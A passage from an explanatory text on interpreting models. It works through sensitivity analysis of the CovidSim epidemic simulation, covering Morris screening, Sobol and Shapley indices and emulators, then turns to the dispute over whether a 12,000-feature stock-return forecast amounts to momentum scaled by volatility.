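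## Sensitivity analysis of an epidemic model with 940 parameters

Anyone with a copy of CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, can run it on whatever inputs they like, whereas the outsiders who studied COMPAS had only a fixed set of past scores. CovidSim places simulated people on a map of population density and lets them infect each other in households, schools, universities and workplaces. It played an important role in the British government's shift from herd immunity to suppressing the coronavirus in spring 2020, according to *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021).

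Unlike the hospital models, which learned their rules from past patients, CovidSim has rules that come mostly from its developers' understanding of how infections spread. The developers also supply its inputs, which are numbers called parameters. One is the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Edeling and colleagues counted 940 parameters in the input file. An epidemiologist can judge whether a latent period of 4.59 days is reasonable, but she can't tell from the file how much the predicted number of deaths depends on it. To find out, she has to vary the inputs and see how the prediction changes.

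### One input at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to its best estimate, move one input to each end of its plausible range, then reset it and repeat with the next. For 940 inputs this takes 1,881 runs, one with every input at its best estimate and two for each input. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the input that moved.

The method misses interactions. In this invented example, two inputs determine the number of deaths.

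| Contacts despite social distancing | Delay before sick people isolate | Deaths (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Short | 14 |
| Few | Long | 16 |
| Many | Short | 18 |
| Many | Long | 32 |

Compared with the first row, a longer delay adds 2 and more contacts add 4. A modeller who changed one input at a time would expect 20 in the worst case, but the model gives 32.

Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) uses geometry to show how little of the input space is covered by changing one input at a time. If the inputs' ranges form the sides of a cube, this method starts at the centre and can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tried lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With three inputs, that ball fills 52 per cent of the cube. With ten it fills 0.25 per cent, and with 19 about one part in 11 million.

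The geometry shows how much room the model has for surprises, but not whether it contains any. If the inputs' effects add up, moving each input along its own range reveals everything the model can do within those ranges. But a modeller rarely knows this in advance. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that only about 7 per cent of the models were clearly linear. Yet 34 per cent of the papers varied one input at a time, 41 per cent varied inputs together, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) reported an earlier count that put the share of flawed analyses at 96 per cent for 2014. That count was probably too high, because its keyword search could miss papers using simple but adequate methods.

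Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the habit persists. Researchers copy the methods of well-known papers, and many lack the statistical training to use others. Moving many inputs at once also makes a model more likely to crash, although crashes are a good way to find bugs. A thorough analysis may also produce a range of outcomes wider than the person who commissioned it wants.

### Morris screening

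A method named after the statistician Max Morris keeps the idea of moving one input at a time but repeats it from many starting points:

1. Choose a random setting of all the inputs and run the model.
2. Change one input by a fixed step and run the model again. The change in the output, divided by the step, is that input's elementary effect.
3. Leave that input at its new value and change the next one, until every input has moved once.
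4. Start again from another random setting.

With *p* inputs and *r* starting points, this takes *r*(*p* + 1) runs, so 940 inputs and ten starting points take 9,410. The analyst then computes the average size of each input's effects and how much they vary. In the example above, extra contacts add 4 if the delay is short and 16 if it is long, for an average of 10. The longer delay adds 2 or 14, for an average of 8. The analyst can't tell from the variation whether it comes from an interaction or from a curve in the input's own effect. The method is therefore most useful for discarding inputs that hardly matter anywhere.

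Such a ranking covers only the inputs that the analyst varies. *Elementary Effects Analysis of factors controlling COVID-19 infections in computational simulation* (2020) applied the method to four inputs of another simulation and found that social distancing and masks were important. The researchers kept the properties of the virus fixed, so they could not tell whether those measures mattered more or less than, for example, its infectiousness.

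### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the output. The analyst gives every input a probability distribution and varies them all together. Each input *xᵢ* then gets two indices:

first-order: *Sᵢ* = V(E[*y* | *xᵢ*]) / V(*y*)

total effect: *Tᵢ* = E[V(*y* | all inputs except *xᵢ*)] / V(*y*)

Here *y* is the output, E is an average and V is a variance. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value. The total effect is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true values of all the other inputs. It includes all interactions involving the input.

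Suppose all four rows of the example are equally likely. The average number of deaths is 20, and the variance is (6² + 4² + 2² + 12²)/4 = 50. The averages for few and many contacts are 15 and 25, which have a variance of 25, so the first-order index for contacts is 25/50 = 0.50. The averages for a short and a long delay are 16 and 24, which have a variance of 16, so the index for delay is 16/50 = 0.32. The two first-order effects together account for 82 per cent of the variance, and the interaction between contacts and delay accounts for the other 18 per cent.

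The total effect of contacts is the average variance in deaths when the delay is held fixed, divided by the overall variance of 50. With a short delay, deaths are 14 or 18, and the variance is 4. With a long delay, they are 16 or 32, and the variance is 64. The average of the two variances is 34, so the total effect is 34/50 = 0.68. This is the sum of 0.50 from contacts alone and 0.18 from the interaction. The total effect of the delay is 0.50.

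A high first-order index helps identify which input to measure more precisely. An input can be fixed at a constant value if its total effect is close to zero. A first-order index of zero is not enough, because the input can still matter a great deal in combination with others. Neither index shows whether an input raises or lowers the output.

To estimate the indices, an analyst can draw two tables of random settings with *N* rows each. For every input, she copies the first table and replaces that input's column with the one from the second. Comparing the model's outputs for this copy with those for the first table gives the input's total effect, since only that input differs, and comparing them with those for the second table gives its first-order index, since only that input is shared. This requires *N*(*p* + 2) runs for *p* inputs. With 940 inputs and *N* = 1,000, that is 942,000 runs,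 or about 18 years on one machine if each takes ten minutes.

*DEpiABS* (2026), a paper on a newer epidemic simulator, uses a more computationally demanding plan of 1,024 × (2*p* + 2) runs. The researchers argue that the results support the simulator's realism because the inputs' order of influence matched their expectations. This is the same check the estate agent made, applied to a ranking instead of to coefficients. It could catch a gross error, but a model with the wrong rules could easily produce the same order.

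### Emulators and sparse grids

An emulator is a fast statistical model that imitates a slow simulation. The analyst runs the simulation a few hundred or thousand times, fits the emulator to the results, and computes the sensitivity indices on the emulator. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, distinguish emulators, which have to be fast and accurate but don't have to be interpretable, from the surrogates that people use as explanations. They warn that an emulator adds its own assumptions and errors to those of the simulation, so the analyst should test it on runs she didn't use to fit it.

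Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, use an emulator called kriging, which interpolates between the runs. Edeling and colleagues used polynomials, which make the indices especially easy to compute. The deaths in the example follow the formula

*y* = 20 + 5*c* + 4*d* + 3*cd*

where *c* is −1 for few contacts and +1 for many, and *d* is −1 for a short delay and +1 for a long one. The squares of the last three coefficients are 25, 16 and 9, which are the parts of the variance that the hand calculation found. With suitable polynomials, the same rule works for any number of independent inputs.

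The analyst still has to choose which input values to run the simulation with. A full grid with three values for each of 19 inputs has 3¹⁹ points, or about 1.2 billion. A sparse grid leaves out most of these combinations but can still be large. *VECMAtk* (2020) describes one with 15,121 runs for only six inputs of another Covid-19 simulation.

Edeling and colleagues used an adaptive version, which builds the grid as it goes:

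1. Run the simulation with every input at the middle of its range.
2. For each input, try a few more values while the others stay in the middle.
3. Compare these new runs with what the current polynomial predicts for them.
4. Keep the new points from the input with the largest average error, and refit the polynomial.
5. Repeat, now also considering finer steps for the inputs already chosen and combinations of them, until the budget runs out.

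Inputs that hardly matter stay in the middle of their ranges and use few runs. The budget was 3,000 runs for each scenario with 19 inputs. The two-table method with *N* = 1,000 would have needed 21,000 runs.

The saving depends on the program trying two inputs together only after it has chosen each of them separately. If two inputs matter only in combination, and neither has any effect while the other is in the middle of its range, the program detects no error when it moves either one and may never try them together. Such exact cancellation is probably rare in an epidemic model, but the adaptive method starts with the same weakness as moving one input at a time.

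### From 940 parameters to 19

Edeling and colleagues acknowledge that even the adaptive method could not have handled all 940 inputs. They chose which ones to vary themselves, with advice from the Imperial team that had developed CovidSim. Many inputs, such as those for vaccination, were easy to exclude because the Covid-19 simulations didn't use them. Across the whole study, they varied only 60 inputs.

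The researchers sorted the parameters into three groups, for interventions, the disease, and the spatial network of contacts. They ran an exploratory analysis on each group and kept every parameter that the adaptive program had chosen at least once. This left 19, which they then varied together. A parameter that matters only in combination with one from another group could have dropped out at this stage.

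The published abstract says that the output is most sensitive to these 19 of the 940 parameters. The study supports this claim only for the 60 parameters it varied, because the other 880 stayed fixed. Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) similarly reported that three of the 940 parameters caused half of the overall variation, but they caused half of only the variation that came from changing 19 parameters.

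The first cut relied on expert intuition, which sensitivity analysis was supposed to replace. Asking the people who knew the code was reasonable, but they are also the most likely to have missed the same things when writing it and when choosing inputs. The researchers could have tested the cut with Sobol indices, which can treat a group of inputs as one, a property that Saltelli and colleagues consider essential for a good method. Treating all the excluded inputs as one group and the 60 as another would take only 4*N* runs, however many inputs each group contains. If the excluded group had a total effect near zero, they could have ignored it. They would still have had to choose plausible ranges for hundreds of inputs, which may be more work than the runs.

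### What drove the predicted deaths

Edeling and colleagues analysed two scenarios with the same four interventions: closing schools and universities, isolating suspected cases, quarantining their households, and general social distancing. The closures and distancing switched on when weekly new intensive-care cases rose above one threshold, and off when they fell below another. The scenarios also fixed R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune.

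| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Thresholds for switching on and off | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Variance due to the top three inputs | About 50% | About 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 first-order effects | Just under 80% | About 90% |
| Relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Magnification | 3.13 | 1.99 |

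The same three inputs had the most influence in both scenarios: the latent period, the delay before suspected cases isolate, and the rate of contact that remains under social distancing. The latent period mattered most at the very beginning, when it determines how fast the first cases multiply, and the other two mattered more after that. Governments can influence those two, as Medical Xpress points out. Research on the virus alone could therefore not have removed all the uncertainty, because part of it was about what people and governments would do.

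Interactions accounted for only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variance, so varying one input at a time might have identified much the same leading inputs. But the researchers could know this only after varying the inputs together.

According to the abstract, CovidSim magnifies uncertainty in its inputs by up to 300 per cent. This figure refers to the ratio in the last row of the table. Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged across inputs for the input spread and over time for the spread in deaths. In the first scenario, it was about three times as large for deaths as for the inputs, an increase of about 213 per cent.

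This ratio also depends on how many uncertain inputs a model has. In a model that just multiplies eight independent inputs, each with a relative spread of 0.195, doubling any one input only doubles the output, but the output's relative spread is about three times that of each input. A magnification of 3 is therefore not a sign that CovidSim is unstable or has a coding error, but it does mean that nobody should have treated a single run as a forecast. In the first scenario, a single run predicted roughly 9,000 deaths, the average prediction was almost double that, and a few runs predicted five or six times the figure that Imperial had published. In the second, a single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200.

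### Ranges and exclusions shape the ranking

Sobol indices measure how much an input affects the model's output over the range the analyst gives it. Edeling and colleagues based the ranges for their 19 inputs on data or expert opinion and treated every value within a range as equally likely.

| Input | Group | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rate under social distancing | Intervention | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
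| Delay before cases isolate (days) | Intervention | 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Households' compliance with quarantine | Intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Latent period (days) | Disease | 4.59 | 3 to 6 |
| Random contacts of people with symptoms | Spatial | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

All seven spatial inputs could vary by 20 per cent on either side of their defaults, while the delay before isolation could fall by 50 per cent or rise by 250 per cent. If an input's effect is roughly linear, its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the width of its range. With a range of 20 per cent either side, the delay would have contributed about one fifty-sixth as much variance. The researchers found that the intervention inputs mattered most and the spatial inputs had comparatively small effects, but the choice of ranges made that result more likely. The finding could still be right, since experts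 may have known less about the delays, but it depends on their judgment of how much they knew.

The ranges can also shift the predictions. The average delay in the study was two days, twice the default, so in a typical run people isolated later than the Imperial team had assumed. This may partly explain why the average number of deaths was so much higher, although the range for compliance had the opposite effect.

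Edeling and colleagues admit that they could have chosen a range of 15 per cent instead of 20 for one input, and they designed the magnification ratio partly to reduce the effect of such choices. A modeller with a stake in the outcome could choose ranges to get the result they want. Saltelli and colleagues warn that some people adjust the ranges until the output looks acceptable, and they recommend auditing the ranges when a model guides policy.

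The choice of what to hold fixed may matter even more. Edeling and colleagues treated R₀ as part of the scenario, so it could not appear in the ranking. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), a paper on using language models to reason about simulations, reports a sensitivity analysis of a Covid-19 model in which R₀ had the largest effect of four inputs on the peak of infections, with a score of 5.57. The contact rate came second with 2.35. In CovidSim, a single run predicted about 9,500 deaths in the first scenario and at least 50,000 in the second, and the difference came entirely from R₀ and the thresholds. The finding that three inputs explain most of the variance therefore comes from an analysis that held two of the most powerful settings fixed.

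### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

The division of variance into first-order effects and interactions works only if the inputs are independent. Suppose the output is the sum of two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The output's variance is then 3.8. Someone who learns one input can also predict most of the other, so each first-order index is 0.95, and the two add up to 1.9. Someone who already knows one input learns little from the other, so each total effect is only 0.05. With independent inputs, an input's total effect is never smaller than its first-order index.

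Shapley effects fix this by applying the same rule that divided credit scores among features. The players are now the inputs, and a group's payoff is the share of the variance that disappears when we learn all its inputs. With two inputs, each one's Shapley effect is the average of its first-order index and its total effect. In the correlated example, each input gets (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5. In the example of contacts and delay, contacts get 0.59 and the delay gets 0.41. Iooss and Prieur emphasise that Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to one, even when the inputs are correlated.

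They also note that if two inputs determine each other exactly, they must have equal Shapley effects. This holds even if the model ignores one of the two, as with the conditional scores for identical columns.

Edeling and colleagues assumed that all 19 inputs were independent, but some probably aren't. For example, the delays before cases isolate and before their households go into quarantine may both depend on how fast people recognise the symptoms or get a test result. If the two delays tend to be long together, very bad outcomes are more likely than the study suggests.

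The researchers did deal with one obvious case of dependence. CovidSim has 17 inputs for how much people in different age groups mix outside the home. Varying them separately would have broken the age pattern, so the researchers raised all 17 to a common power and varied that power. But 12 of the inputs have a default value of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power, so they tested the uncertainty about contacts only for the three youngest and the two oldest groups.

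### Whether the structure was right

Varying the parameters can't reveal a process that the model leaves out, because the omission is the same in every run and adds nothing to the variance. CovidSim did not explicitly represent infections in hospitals and care homes, which Edeling and colleagues say were a significant share of the British epidemic. It also did not include face masks or contact tracing.

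The researchers compared the predictions with the recorded deaths, and neither scenario matched well. In the first, the whole distribution was clearly below the recorded number. They also tried thresholds of about 238 and 46 intensive-care cases, estimated from hospital data, but the match was still poor. This may be partly because the model leaves out care homes. But the simulated epidemic also began too slowly, and the researchers conclude that the real one must have started earlier than the Imperial team had assumed. A model with the right structure but the wrong starting date would fail in a similar way, so we can't tell from this comparison alone what was wrong.

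A more direct test is to change the model's structure and run it again. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* reports three such changes to its epidemic model.

| Change | Peak of infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People mix through a network of contacts instead of evenly | +14.9% | +8,855 |
| Immunity fades (180 days) instead of lasting | +22.3% | +15,240 |
| Severe cases dominate instead of mild ones | +8.1% | +31,100 |

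The third change had the smallest effect on the peak but the largest on deaths, so the ranking of the changes depends on which output the analyst chooses. This method also tests only alternatives that someone has thought of and programmed, so it would not have revealed the importance of care homes unless a modeller had already suspected it.

The output that mattered in March 2020 was arguably the difference in deaths between policies. Edeling and colleagues studied deaths under a fixed set of interventions, so their results don't show whether the uncertainty was large enough to change the decision. They point out that the Imperial team had not claimed to predict the death count for the following months. The team's main message was that Britain would need several interventions at once, and that doing nothing would be disastrous. That comparison can hold even if the predicted number of deaths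 is wrong by a factor of three. To check whether it did, an analyst would have to run the model under both policies with the same inputs each time, and use the difference in deaths as the output.

### Applying the methods to a trained predictor

The position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* treats simulations and models learned from data as part of the same subject. The formulas are the same for both, but some of the difficulties differ. Computing time, the main obstacle for CovidSim, is rarely a problem for a trained predictor. With 10,000 features and *N* = 1,000, computing Sobol indices takes about ten million predictions, which a computer can often make in minutes, so there is little need for an emulator. The analyst also doesn't have to guess the ranges, because the data show how each feature varies.

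However, independence is a much worse assumption for medical or financial data than for CovidSim. Two of CovidSim's parameters may be related, but in medical or financial data nearly every feature overlaps with many others. Drawing each feature separately produces unrealistic inputs, as marginal Shapley values do, while preserving the correlations requires a model of how thousands of features vary together. Palar and colleagues also list highly correlated inputs among the main weaknesses of current explanation methods. They recommend using sensitivity analysis to find the dominant inputs overall and attribution to examine individual cases, but correlation is a problem for both.

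Permutation importance is closely related to the total effect. If the features are independent and the model's predictions are exactly right, shuffling one feature raises the mean squared error by twice its total effect times the variance of the output. When the predictions are wrong, the two measures can differ greatly, because permutation importance compares predictions with actual outcomes, while Sobol indices use only the predictions. Sobol indices can therefore look orderly even for a model fitted to pure noise.

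A high index also means something different in a trained predictor than in a simulation. Changing the delay before isolation in CovidSim represents people isolating sooner or later, and if the model's rules are right, the change in simulated deaths estimates the real effect. In the pneumonia model, a high index for asthma would show only how much the prediction depends on whether the patient's record lists asthma, not how asthma affects the patient's risk.

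In a trained predictor, the closest equivalent of CovidSim's parameters is the coefficients or weights, not the features. Their values are uncertain, but varying them one by one makes little sense because they were fitted together. Analysts can instead refit the model on resampled data, as a study of the 70-gene score did, and measure how much the predictions change for the same people. Varying only the features ignores the uncertainty in the fitted model.

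## A stock market forecast built from 12,000 features

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) studied a stock market forecast that uses up to 12,000 random formulas as features, fitted to as little as 12 months of data. They reported that adding features made the forecasts more useful to an investor, although textbooks advise keeping the number of features well below the number of observations. Nobody can check such a model one coefficient at a time, because people have no expectations about a random formula as doctors and epidemiologists do about asthma or a latent period. But an analyst can rewrite each forecast exactly as a weighted sum of 12 past returns, and those weights are now central to a dispute about what the model does.

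### Random features and ridge regression

The model predicts next month's return on a broad index of American shares. Its raw inputs are 15 monthly figures that economists have long used for this purpose, such as dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the market's latest return. The details and results below come from the working paper by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022).

They expanded the 15 inputs with random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007:

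1. Draw 15 random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Multiply each of the month's inputs by one of these numbers, add up the results and double the total.
3. Take the sine and the cosine of that figure. These are two features.
4. Repeat with new random numbers. After 6,000 rounds there are 12,000 features.

The random numbers then stay the same every month. Each feature is a wave that rises and falls as the inputs change, and a sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth relationship between the inputs and the return.

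With 12 months of data and 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Suppose the data consisted of a single month with a return of 3 per cent, in which three features all had the value 1. Any three coefficients that add up to 3 would reproduce the return, including (3, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (10, −5, −2). Ridge regression chooses by adding a penalty for large coefficients. It minimises

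Σ(return − prediction)² + λ × Σ(coefficient)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ shrinks towards zero, the method settles on the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares, which here is (1, 1, 1). Statisticians call this limit ridgeless regression.

Extra features can help because of the preference for small coefficients. In the example, the smallest sum of squared coefficients is 9 with one feature, 3 with three features and 0.009 with 1,000. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) explains that more features give more perfect fits to choose from, so the chosen coefficients are smaller and the forecasts swing less. The risk of wild forecasts is greatest when the numbers of features and observations are about equal, because there is little or no choice of fit and the coefficients can be huge. When Kelly and colleagues applied ridgeless regression to the 15 raw inputs and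 12 months of data, the worst monthly loss was 98 standard deviations.

### Results from 1930 to 2020

A backtest applies a forecasting rule to past data, using only what was known before each forecast. Kelly and colleagues had data from 1926 to 2020 and needed the first few years to prepare the inputs. Each month, they fitted the model to the previous 12, 60 or 120 months and took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. They repeated the backtest with 1,000 sets of random numbers and averaged the results.

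The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The information ratio is the same calculation for the part of the return that holding the market doesn't explain. The table compares the 12,000-feature model with a linear model of the 15 inputs, both fitted with a heavy penalty. The ratios are annual.

| Months of data | Model | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Worst month, in standard deviations |
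|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 inputs | 0.46 | 0.33 | −2.4 |
| 12 | 12,000 features | 0.47 | 0.31 | −1.2 |
| 60 | 15 inputs | 0.44 | 0.10 | −1.4 |
| 60 | 12,000 features | 0.42 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 120 | 15 inputs | 0.49 | 0.13 | −0.8 |
| 120 | 12,000 features | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.3 |

The working paper's introduction describes 0.47 as an improvement over holding the market, but its results table gives 0.47 as the strategy's Sharpe ratio. The figure adjusted for the market is 0.31, with a t-statistic of 2.9 (values above about 2 count as statistically significant).

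With 12 months of data, the 15-input model does as well as the larger model on both ratios. The larger model has smaller losses, higher information ratios with longer windows, and a significant information ratio of 0.26 relative to the 15-input model. So the extra features may help, but they aren't needed for the most surprising result, that a model can time the market after training on a single year of data.

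Kelly and colleagues also found that the strategy cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample, and they concluded that it had learned to do so.

### Coefficients with no right sign

An economist might expect high dividend yields to go with high future returns, but she can't have a similar expectation about the sine of a random mixture of 15 inputs. The sign of its coefficient is arbitrary. If all 15 random weights had come out with the opposite sign, which was equally likely, the sine and its coefficient would both have changed sign and the forecast would have been the same.

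The data don't determine the coefficients either. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026) points out that when features outnumber observations, any rule for picking one solution amounts to an assumption about the part of the coefficients that the data don't determine. In the one-month example, the penalty was the only reason to choose (1, 1, 1).

### From 12,000 coefficients to 12 weights

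Let *sⱼ* be the list of features for past month *j*, *rⱼ* the return that followed, and β the list of coefficients. A dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result for two months' features measures how similar the months are.

1. Ridge regression minimises Σ(*rⱼ* − *sⱼ*·β)² + λβ·β.
2. At the minimum, a tiny change in any coefficient makes no difference, which requires λβ = Σ(*rⱼ* − *sⱼ*·β)*sⱼ*.
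3. Therefore β = Σ*aⱼsⱼ*, where *aⱼ* = (*rⱼ* − *sⱼ*·β)/λ. All 12,000 coefficients follow from 12 numbers, one per month.
4. Substituting this β into the definition of *aⱼ* gives 12 equations for the 12 numbers. Their solution is *a* = (*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*r*, where *K* is the table of similarities between the past months and *I* is the identity matrix.
5. The forecast for a new month with features *s* is *s*·β = Σ*aⱼ*(*s*·*sⱼ*). This equals Σ*wⱼrⱼ*, with weights *w* = (*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*k*, where *k* lists the similarities between the new month and the past ones.

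These steps are exact, whereas a surrogate only approximates its model. *Towards A Unified Analysis of Random Fourier Features* (2018) gives both forms of the regression, one with a coefficient per feature and one with a number per training case. Analysts normally use random features to avoid the second form, because they may have millions of cases. With 12 cases and 12,000 features, the second form is far smaller.

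The random numbers also have little effect on the forecasts. Because cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b* = cos(*a* − *b*), each sine and cosine pair adds the cosine of a difference to the similarity of two months. Averaged over many random draws, this similarity approaches exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the months' 15 inputs. It is 1 for identical months and close to 0 for very different ones. With 6,000 pairs, the random error is less than about 0.01, so a new set of 12,000 features would produce almost the same forecasts, even though its coefficients would be entirely different.

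Here is an example with three past months and λ = 1. Suppose the inputs drift so that months one step apart have a similarity of 0.5, months two steps apart 0.25, and months three steps apart 0.125. The weights then solve

2*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ + 0.25*w*₃ = 0.5
0.5*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ + 0.5*w*₃ = 0.25
0.25*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ + 2*w*₃ = 0.125

Each 2 is a month's similarity to itself (1) plus λ. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more turbulent economy, in which the three similarities are only 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008.

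| Past month | Return | Weight, calm inputs | Weight, turbulent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +3% | 0.232 | 0.099 |
| One before | −1% | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| Two before | +2% | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Forecast | | +0.67% | +0.29% |

The latest return dominates both forecasts, and turbulence makes the forecast smaller. The returns themselves played no part in setting the weights.

### Momentum scaled by volatility

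Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the real strategy works like this example. Most of the 15 inputs change slowly, so within a 12-month window the latest months are usually the most similar to the present. Giving the most weight to the latest returns produces a momentum strategy, which bets that the market will keep moving in its recent direction. When the inputs fluctuate more, all past months are less similar to the present, and the bets shrink.

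Nagel used the original study's replication data to compute the 12 weights for each month, with 12,000 features and almost no penalty. On average, the latest return had the largest weight. The weights were larger overall when the inputs were calm than when they were volatile.

The derivation is exact for these weights, but the formula exp(−2*d*²) is not, because Kelly and colleagues rescaled the features within each window. Nagel found that forecasts from a slightly adjusted formula had a correlation of 0.93 with the originals.

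He then wrote a rule that needs no regression:

forecast = 0.05 × (12 × latest return + 11 × the one before + … + 1 × the oldest) / (78 × average variance of the inputs)

The weights from 12 down to 1 add up to 78. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000 features. (Nagel left out a volatility adjustment to returns. With it, he reproduced the original study's figure of about 0.30.) After he controlled for the market and the simple rule, the information ratio of the 12,000 features fell to 0.10, with a t-statistic of 0.9. The simple rule also cut its holdings before recessions, because the inputs tend to be more volatile around those times.

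Every ridge regression with a fixed penalty sets its weights without using the outcomes, so fixed weights are not a fault in themselves. With a century of data, the months most similar to the present might be in 1955 and 1987, and the returns that followed them would be evidence about what happens in such conditions. But 12 months of data include no such months, so the method averages recent returns.

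### Reversed returns and scrambled inputs

If the model had learned from the data that momentum is profitable, it should stop following momentum when momentum loses money. Nagel tested this by adding an artificial series to the market's returns so that falls tended to follow rises. Each month's value in the series was a random shock minus a fifth of the shock from each of the previous two months. He then reran the whole procedure.

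The model with 12,000 features kept following a momentum strategy, and its information ratio fell to −0.19, compared with −0.43 for the simple rule. The model's t-statistic is only −1.8, so the loss alone isn't conclusive. The shocks had a standard deviation of 10 per cent a month, which adds a lot of noise. But the persistence of the strategy matters more than the size of the loss. It follows almost directly from the algebra, because the weights depend on the inputs and not on the returns being predicted.

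A second test changed the inputs instead. Nagel split each input's monthly movement into a part predictable from its previous value and a surprise, then reversed the sign of each surprise at random. This destroyed most of the information in the direction of the movements but kept their size and the inputs' persistence. The information ratio hardly changed, falling from 0.26 to 0.23. A model that relied on the direction of bond returns or inflation should have done much worse. Nagel acknowledges that the test can't rule out that the model had learned some way in which the size of the movements predicts returns.

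Kelly and colleagues had already answered a simpler version of the momentum objection, which they credited to Nagel, the journal's editor. They replied that the strategy earned significant profits beyond those of an ordinary 12-month momentum strategy. They also measured how much worse the forecasts became when they left out one input at a time. The three inputs that mattered most were all fast-moving: the market's latest return, the return on long-term bonds, and a measure of the return on risky corporate bonds.

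Both findings are compatible with Nagel's account. Ordinary momentum doesn't adjust its bets to the volatility of the inputs. Fast-moving inputs would matter whether the model used the direction of their movements or only their size, so leaving them out can't show which it used. The test with reversed surprises suggests that it used only their size.

### The reply and the state of the dispute

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the recent challenges "ultimately have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings" of the original study. According to Nagel, they also ran a placebo test with artificial inputs that changed as slowly as the real ones. The strategy failed on these inputs, so slow movement alone can't produce its profits. Nagel doesn't find this surprising, because the artificial inputs had constant volatility, so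 the strategy had no changes in volatility to scale its bets by.

Other critics question how the original study measured performance. As Nagel recounts, Jonathan Berk objected that nobody could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 strategies. Daniel Buncic found that the benefit of adding features disappears if one averages the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. This reply is reasonable, but it means the number of features in each regression isn't a good measure of complexity.

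Nagel concentrated on the version with almost no penalty, whereas Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, examined the heavily penalised version, which produced the headline results. They found that this version's forecasts from 12-month windows had a correlation of 97.5 per cent with a plain average of the past 12 returns. This may be because, in the formula for the weights, *w* is close to *k*/λ when λ is much larger than the similarities. If the similarities also don't differ much, the forecast is a scaled-down average.

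Nagel also calculated how much a model could learn from 12 months of data even if it had exactly the right 12,000 features. In a simulated market as predictable as the one in the original study's theory, the annual Sharpe ratio would be 0.017. Even without noise in the returns, it would be only about 0.10. This argument is weaker than the one from the weights because it assumes unrelated features, whereas the real 12,000 all come from 15 inputs and overlap heavily. With 120 unrelated features, the Sharpe ratio would be 0.17. Kelly and Malamud's reply makes a relevant distinction between "nominal" and "effective" complexity.

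The broader claim is that large models with suitable penalties often beat small ones that leave out relevant information. Kelly and colleagues prove a version of this, under certain assumptions, for models that only approximate the truth. Kelly says it doesn't justify adding arbitrary inputs. In a June 2025 draft, Nagel called the apparent virtue of complexity in these forecasts an illusion. In his August version, he accepts the broader claim and denies only that it explains success with such short windows. He points to a related model of individual shares that did better with 30 years of data than with one year, and takes this as a sign that it was learning something real.

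The dispute was still active in 2026. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) reports that the complex model does no better than a model with only a constant. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses up to 20,000 random features to estimate how predictable returns could be if data were plentiful. On 12-month windows, Nagel has the stronger case, because anyone with the replication data can compute the weights and see which are largest.

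### What the backtest could not decide

The backtest used held-out data, and its t-statistic of 2.9 makes pure luck an unlikely explanation for the profits. But the model would have made money in those years whether it had learned from the economic inputs or mechanically followed momentum, so the backtest couldn't show which it was doing.

The difference matters to an investor because momentum may stop working. Kelly and colleagues report that average returns and information ratios after 1974 were about half their earlier levels. Nagel finds that almost all the gains came before or during the 1970s. The asthma term in the pneumonia model had the same weakness, since it would have passed any test on patients who received the same care.

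New data arrive too slowly to settle the question. The t-statistic of an information ratio is roughly the ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.3 needs about 44 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Investors have only one market history, which researchers have already searched many times, whereas the MINDACT trial could enrol thousands of women and assign treatments at random. Artificial data helped because Nagel could create a market in which learning and momentum would lead to different bets.

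### When a model can be rewritten this way

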